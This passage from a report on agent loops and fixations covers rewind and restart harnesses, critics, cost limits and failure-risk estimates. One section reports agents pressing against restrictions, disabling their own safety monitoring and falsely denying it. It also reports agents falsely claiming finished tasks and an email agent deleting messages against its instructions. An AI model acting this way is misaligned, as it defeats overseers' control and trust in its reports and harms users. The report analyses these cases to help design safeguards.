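Without resets, 18 of 20 runs ended in a formatting failure and one solved its task. With resets, none ended in a formatting failure, but all 20 ran out of calls without solving their tasks, and the average cost rose by 57%. The reset stopped the loop but left any wrong edits in the files. The tasks may also have been too hard for the model.

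### Going back to a checkpoint

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves an agent's files as well as its context at every step. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier step to return to and writes a note about what it tried. The harness then restores the files and context from that step and adds the note to the context.

The researchers collected 50 runs in which the agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row. They continued each run from two identical copies, only one of which could rewind. Both copies received a message pointing out the repeated failure and asking for a different approach. The agent recovered in 30% of the runs with rewinding and 8% of those without.

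They also removed parts of the system and measured success on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. One restored only the context, so the agent's history no longer matched its files. The other left out the note, so the agent returned to the same context as before and probably made the same choice again, since these experiments used greedy decoding. Gumaan found the same problem with deleting failures.

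One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that could not rewind was unable to recreate the originals. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, losing its finished repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. With rewinding, the agent returned to the step just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

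The system cannot undo network requests or other effects outside the agent's workspace. The tests also included an automatic checker that showed the agent which requirement it had failed, an advantage many real tasks lack.

### When a restart is worth it

A restart can also throw away a run that would have succeeded. Jain and Vedam calculate the change in the success rate as

$$\text{gain} = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\phi\,(1-p).$$

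Here $q$ is the chance that the current run would succeed, and $p$ is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The detector flags a share $\tau$ of failing runs and a share $\phi$ of successful ones. With $q = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.1$, the detector is right 90% of the time and the gain is $0.5p - 0.05$. Restarting flagged runs then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if $p = 0.8$, but lowers it by 5 points if $p = 0$.

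The best time to restart also depends on the model. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of 30 calls, restarting after 16 calls raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points. The same rule lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 69% to 26%, because that model often needed more than 16 calls. Luna's gain came from one failed attempt at one task.

When a monitor stops an agent by mistake, keeping the agent's work can reduce the harm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a small monitor stops coding runs that seem likely to fail, and a fresh agent can inspect the old edits and apply or ignore them. This raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. Among the runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, the new attempt failed in 8.8% with the edits and 27.5% without them. Restarting with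 the edits used 44% more tokens than ordinary runs, while restarting without them used 18% more.

Wang and colleagues pass on edits instead of a written summary because they found that long summaries kept the new attempt close to the old reasoning. But Zhuang and colleagues found that their notes helped. A short record of what failed may be safer than a full account of the agent's thinking, but neither group compared the two.

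### Handing over to another model

Jev, the fast model that kept opening and closing the microwave, succeeded more often when Yu and colleagues blocked it from repeating an action a third time in the same state. They compared this with letting a larger language model take the next two actions.

| Method | Household tasks | Navigation | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 78% | 39% | 54% |
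| Block the repeated action | 89% | 62% | 66% |
| Hand over to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for two actions | 95% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash throughout | 94% | 98% | 92% |

Handing over solved far more of the navigation tasks than blocking did, even though it reduced repetition less. Jev alone went over the repetition limit 5,462 times, compared with 282 times with handing over and 42 with blocking. A stuck agent needs a useful alternative, and Jev's next-best option often wasn't useful.

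The timing of handovers probably matters too. With GLM-5.3 as the helper, the agent solved 99% of navigation tasks when it handed over at loops and 74% when it handed over at random moments, with about the same amount of help. Part of this gap may be because the random handovers lasted only one action.

A handover comes too late if the agent has already done permanent damage. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 cooking games when it played alone, but only 83 when it took over from Jev after Jev got stuck in a loop. Jev had already lost the other 17 by taking an irreversible action. Preventing such losses requires checking actions before the agent takes them, whether or not it is in a loop.

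Counts of successful recoveries are much weaker evidence when there is no comparison group. *CANDID* (2026) reports that its loop-recovery module was triggered in 34 successful tasks and changed an action in 26 of them, but some of those tasks might have succeeded without the module.

### Critics that share the mistake

The harness for Gemini's *Pokémon Blue* runs used a second Gemini instance as a critic. According to the description that Peleg Pelc and colleagues reproduce, the critic read the same context as the player every 25 turns, criticized the player's performance and tried to point out hallucinations. The harness replaced the action history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. At turn 125, the critic could therefore read the first 100 turns only in summary.

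*Gemini 2.5* reports that the critic itself caused some of the player's fixations. False information in the context could also lead to strange strategies, such as letting every Pokémon faint in order to be teleported out of a place instead of trying to leave it. If the false information is that there is no exit, a critic that reads the same context may accept this plan.

Asking the critic more often does not solve this, because reviews that all start from the same false goal are not independent and could all miss the same error. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of catching the error, the probability that at least one of the 40 reviews in 1,000 turns would catch it would be $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or about 98.5%.

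As in the sales example, an independent critic needs the raw tool results as well as the agent's summary. It should also receive the user's original request and be able to run its own checks. Forming a view before reading the agent's conclusion would also help.

Using a different model helps with errors that come from a model's weights. A second copy of Gemini, for example, would share the mix-up behind Gemini's search for tea. But a different model can still be misled if it reads the same false note.

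A stronger critic can also worsen an agent's performance. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives a coding agent feedback during its run. The feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. Agents can also ignore good advice. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends corrections to coding agents. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the agent had ignored the correction in 37%.

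Giving a stuck agent more time does not necessarily help either. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), most computer-use agents recovered less often when given more recovery steps.

### Preventing loops in the harness

A tool result should indicate whether it is complete. A reply such as "rows 1–20 of 18,204; use the export tool for the rest" would have shown the looping agent at Funnel that repeating its query was pointless. This precaution is sensible, but little controlled evidence supports it. In Gumaan's experiments, adding detail to error messages barely changed the chance of a repeated call, and quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely.

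The harness can also use its log to remind the model of failed attempts. Gumaan's results suggest giving the model a description of each failure instead of the original call. The message "attempt 1 failed" reduced the chance of a repeat about as much as a fuller description, but the model needs the details to choose a better action.

A run needs a clear definition of success before it starts. Nwaneri (2026), in *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop*, asks developers to write down what the agent does, what it does not do and what "done" looks like in one sentence. The harness can check whether the agent has completed "list every page with a missing title, then stop", but "audit the site" gives it nothing to check.

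The agent also needs a way to report failure. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, the agent can end its run by calling a tool that reports either success or failure. But if items remain on its to-do list, the harness first sends it a reminder to continue. If an item is impossible, these reminders could prolong a loop.

Hard limits are the last resort. Hou and colleagues list caps on turns, time, retries, spending and recursion (how deeply a process can call itself). Different caps catch different failures. Nwaneri cites a Claude Code loop that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, and a group of four agents that looped for eleven days and cost $47,000. Assuming even spending, a 24-hour limit would have stopped the second loop after about $4,300 but would not have stopped the first. A $1,000 limit would have stopped the first within about 20 minutes and the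 second within six hours.

The cost of a loop also grows faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads its history each time. If every call adds 100 tokens, the model reads a total of

$$100 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ calls. That is 127,500 tokens for 50 calls and 505,000 for 100, so halving the call limit cuts the maximum by about three quarters. Storing processed text for reuse lowers the price but does not remove the growth.

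### A policy for one repeated call

The policy below combines several of these measures. The harness counts a call as repeated only if its tool, arguments and result match those of an earlier call and nothing relevant has changed in between. It ignores details such as timestamps when comparing results. In this example, an agent keeps requesting the same 20-row preview.

| Request | What the harness does |
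|---|---|
| First | Runs the call and labels the result as incomplete |
| Second | Runs it again and adds that the result has not changed |
| Third | Does not run it, warns the agent and suggests another tool |
| Fourth | Restores the context and files from before the first request, and adds a short note about what failed |
| Any further request after the reset | Pauses and sends a person the goal, the results so far and the cost |

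The warning and the final pause follow *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, whose harness skips the third identical call and asks the user for approval if the agent tries again. Yu and colleagues' tests also support stepping in at the third request. Handing over to the larger model at the second or third attempt solved 53 of 60 tasks, while waiting until the fourth solved 47. Handing over at the third needed the fewest calls to the larger model. The policy as a whole is untested. If the agent has sent an email or changed an outside system since the checkpoint, the harness should skip the reset and go straight to a person, because the restored agent might repeat the action.

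Legitimate polling needs a separate rule. An agent waiting for a software build to finish may get the reply "still running" many times, which looks like a loop. Instead of checking repeatedly itself, the agent can give the harness a check to run, a condition to wait for and a deadline. With a one-hour deadline and intervals that start at one minute and double, the harness checks after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes, then at the deadline.

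These checks do not count as repeated calls. The harness calls the model again only when the build finishes or fails, or when the hour is up, so the unchanged replies never accumulate in the context. If the build is still running at the deadline, the agent has to investigate or ask a person whether to keep waiting.

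## What loops and fixations mean for agents that run for weeks

A rare fault becomes likely if an agent runs for long enough. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of entering a loop it cannot leave. The probability that it is stuck after $t$ hours is

$$1 - 0.999^t,$$

which is 2.4% after a day, 15% after a week and 51% after 30 days. An agent that looks reliable in an afternoon's test is therefore slightly more likely than not to get stuck within a month.

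Agents lose far less time if something breaks each loop. An agent works for 1,000 hours on average before each loop starts. If loops last two hours on average, it spends 2 of every 1,002 hours in them, which is about 0.2% of its time, or 1.4 hours in a 30-day month. If nothing breaks the loops, agents with the same hourly risk lose an average of 207 hours each, or 29% of the month.

These calculations assume that the hourly risk stays the same, that agents get stuck independently of one another, and that every hour in a loop does about the same harm. The average can also hide a few very long loops. If 99 loops last one hour and one lasts 101 hours, the average is still two hours, but that one loop accounts for half the lost time.

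### Does the risk stay the same?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on. He based this on tests by METR, which evaluates AI models. At a constant rate, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Task length here means the time a person would need, and the failures include every kind of error, so the results are only a rough guide to loops.

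In later analyses, a rate that falls during a task fitted the same kind of data better, and Ord changed his mind. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether the rate falls. Suppose half of a company's agents have a 0.19% chance of getting stuck each hour and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average starts at 0.1%, but the riskier agents get stuck sooner, so after 30 days the average among those still working is about 0.05%, although no agent has become more reliable. Differences between tasks have the same effect.

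The answer matters a great deal for long runs. Suppose the risk on the first day is 2.4%, as before, and the accumulated risk grows as a power $k$ of the running time. The probability that the agent is stuck by day $d$ is then $1-\exp(-0.024\,d^k)$.

| $k$ | Risk per hour | Stuck after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 17% |
| 1 | Constant | 51% |
| 1.6 | Rises | 99.6% |

Both extremes have some support. According to Zhao's review of earlier work, fits to single runs gave leading models a $k$ between 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest a higher value. If the rate is constant, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a four-hour task of similar difficulty. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the length at which a single run succeeds half the time. In METR's data it was shorter by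 a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6 in Zhao's model.

That estimate assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read in the longer version. The first day of a month-long job may therefore already be riskier than a one-day job, and results from short jobs aren't enough to establish what happens in week four.

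### Wasted money and damaged systems

An hour in a loop can cost far more than an hour of lost work. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a financial-services company's agent for resolving anomalies in an accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour it made over 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

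Churchill attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. An agent that spends only 0.2% of its time in loops still loops for almost an hour and a half in a 30-day month, which is long enough for a failure like this. The earlier loop between four agents took eleven days to cost $47,000, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost.

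Alerts based on spending may come too late. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs an action within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. At the accounting agent's rate, a day's delay would cost $1.2 million. An alert based on the number of calls could go off within minutes.

A spending limit caps the bill but doesn't undo what the calls have already done. The agent that repeated a database query 254 times left the data unchanged, but the accounting agent had permission to write to the company's billing databases. Some writes are safe to repeat and others aren't. Setting a customer's balance to $100 fifty times leaves it at $100, while adding $100 fifty times instead of once leaves an error of $4,900.

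Engineers often protect against this by giving each intended change its own identifier, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. This works when software resends the same request, but fails if the agent treats each attempt as a new change and gives it a new identifier. As a stronger safeguard, Churchill suggests letting the agent only propose changes to the ledger and having a person or a second check apply them.

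Damage to systems may be more common than large bills. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, tallies 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. Deletion of data or code was by far the largest group, and financial harm, which includes runaway bills, was much smaller. But the tally covers all kinds of agent failure, and companies may find it easier to keep quiet about a large bill than about a deleted database.

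### When persistence becomes pressure against limits

An agent's action may fail because something is broken or because somebody has forbidden it. Persistence is useful when something is broken, but if the agent treats a refusal as just another fault, it will keep trying to get around the restriction.

The danger comes from an agent varying its attempts to get past a restriction, since a fixed rule will refuse the same request every time. Claude Mythos Preview made 847 attempts against its silent tool. If an agent tried that many different ways to get past a restriction, and each had a 0.1% chance of finding a gap, it would have a 57% chance of succeeding.

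Some remedies for loops could make this worse. A harness may detect repeated failures and prompt the agent to try something else, which is good advice if the cause is a fault but bad advice if the action is prohibited. Tool results should therefore distinguish faults from prohibitions, and an agent that meets a prohibition should ask a person.

Agents do not always recognise when to ask a person for help. Shapira and colleagues place the agents in their study at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person.

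OpenAI encountered the problem with an internal model it had designed to work for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can stop it.

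In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no "satisfying explanation". It had also not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports.

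Experiments could help separate these explanations. An over-persistent agent would likely remove anything that gets in the way of finishing its task, so it would disable a slow formatting check as readily as a monitor. It would likely leave a monitor alone if removing it didn't help with the task, whereas an agent with a tendency to evade monitoring would disable the monitor even then.

The false denial fits evasion better but doesn't prove it. Several agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't, so a false report can also come from an agent losing track of what it has done. Under either explanation, the immediate result for the people relying on the monitor is that it isn't working.

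### What short tests miss

Suppose a developer tests an agent 100 times for two hours each. If the agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of entering a permanent loop, there is only an 18% chance that this will happen in any of the tests. Even if no test contains a permanent loop, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 1.5% per hour, and an agent with that risk would almost certainly get stuck within a month.

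The developer needs about 3,000 hours of testing to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loop. Running 1,500 two-hour tests would reach that total, but none of them would show what happens in the third hour. Short tests can replace long runs only if the risk of a loop stays constant throughout a run, and the developer most needs to check that assumption.

Some failures depend on a long history or a large amount of data. ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting and had tested it on a dummy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. More tests on the dummy inbox would probably not have revealed the problem.

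OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. Its pre-deployment evaluations had missed several failures of the long-running model, which OpenAI discovered only because staff were using it under close monitoring. OpenAI then built new evaluations from these incidents and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which it says kept the model aligned through longer runs.

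Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the replays covered only problems OpenAI already knew about. The reconstructions were also imperfect, and because of randomness the model did not always attempt the same action again.

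### How loops spread, by accident or on purpose

A fixation can pass from one agent to another through messages. Suppose an agent with a false belief writes to four others, each of which adopts the belief with a probability of 20%. Each affected agent then passes it on to 0.8 others on average, and the belief reaches about

$$\frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

agents, including the first, before it dies out. If the probability of adopting it is 30%, the average is 1.2, and the belief can spread through most of a large group. A modest improvement in how carefully agents check messages could therefore make a large difference.

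Shared memory can spread a mistake faster, because every agent reads the same note. In the invented sales example, ten agents that read the note about Monday's lost data might each add a similar note. The eleven notes would seem to confirm one another, even though they all stem from one mistyped query. To correct the mistake, somebody has to find every copy, including any in the agents' private notes.

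Agents that share a memory, a model or a faulty tool also don't get stuck independently. If ten agents each have a 51% chance of getting stuck within a month, the chance that all ten get stuck is about 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 51% if a single shared fault causes every failure. Backup agents may therefore protect a company much less than it expects.

Shapira and colleagues observed unsafe practices spreading between agents during their two-week study. They set out to find vulnerabilities, not to measure how common they are, so their results show that such spread can happen but not how often.

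An attacker can also cause loops deliberately, to slow a service down or increase its costs. Zhang and colleagues divide the resulting behaviour into two kinds. In "overthinking", the model's output stays relevant to the task and eventually stops, but is much longer than necessary. In "unbounded drift", the task no longer controls the output, and the model may fall into a loop that doesn't end normally. In a group of agents, one hostile message can set off a chain of messages that uses up computing capacity.

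The hourly risk in the earlier calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker can choose the timing and repeat whatever worked, so a loop that almost never occurs by accident may be easy to provoke. The harm can also reach other users of the same service. Capacity can run out quickly even without an attack. When DeepSeek-R1 launched, heavy traffic and the computation needed for the model's long reasoning together disrupted the service.

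Most research on these attacks assumes access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. The survey also finds that researchers have barely studied how an agent's memory affects its use of resources. This is a serious gap for agents that run for weeks, because a harmful instruction saved in memory could start the loop again after the agent restarts.

### Recovery, cheap loops and useful persistence

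There are also good reasons to expect loops to be a smaller problem than the 51% figure suggests, because stronger models seem to be better at escaping them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study behind Ord's analysis, compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions, but both struggled without clear feedback. The comparison is small and old, but OpenAI's success in training a model to remember instructions for longer also supports this expectation.

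METR's data on people suggest that recovery could make a large difference over long runs. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete 25% of three-hour tasks, 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives the prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but points out that averaging over people of different ability would also make the success rate decline more slowly.

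The rate of failure is falling too. METR's 2025 study found that the length of task an agent completes half the time was doubling every seven months. If the failure rate is constant within each task, it halves every seven months. An hourly risk of 0.1% would drop to 0.025% after 14 months, and the chance of getting stuck within 30 days would drop from 51% to 16%. But if developers respond by letting agents run for 120 days, the chance of getting stuck during a run goes back up to 51%.

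Many loops also do little harm, as with the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux. If a harness breaks loops after six minutes on average instead of two hours, an agent with a 0.1% chance per hour of entering a loop spends 0.01% of its time in them. A stuck agent may also just wait. The agents in the Ash and Flux study often got stuck while setting up their software and needed help from a person. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually asked for detailed instructions. Faults in the scheduler may have contributed, but the researchers saw no change after repairing it. The study dates from early 2026, and OpenAI's experience suggests that newer models stop to ask less often.

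Persistence also makes long tasks possible. The model that OpenAI had to pause had previously disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. An agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues took several hours to set up an email service. It researched providers, discovered that some of its assumptions were wrong and tried one fix after another. A simple detector could have flagged its repeated failures as a loop.

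The accounting agent's loop would have been easier to distinguish from useful work, since it made more than four calls per second to repair a single record. A limit of a few hundred calls per hour would have stopped it within minutes, probably without affecting the email agent. Such a limit would do little about an agent that slowly looks for a way around a restriction, because it makes calls at about the same pace as an agent doing its job.
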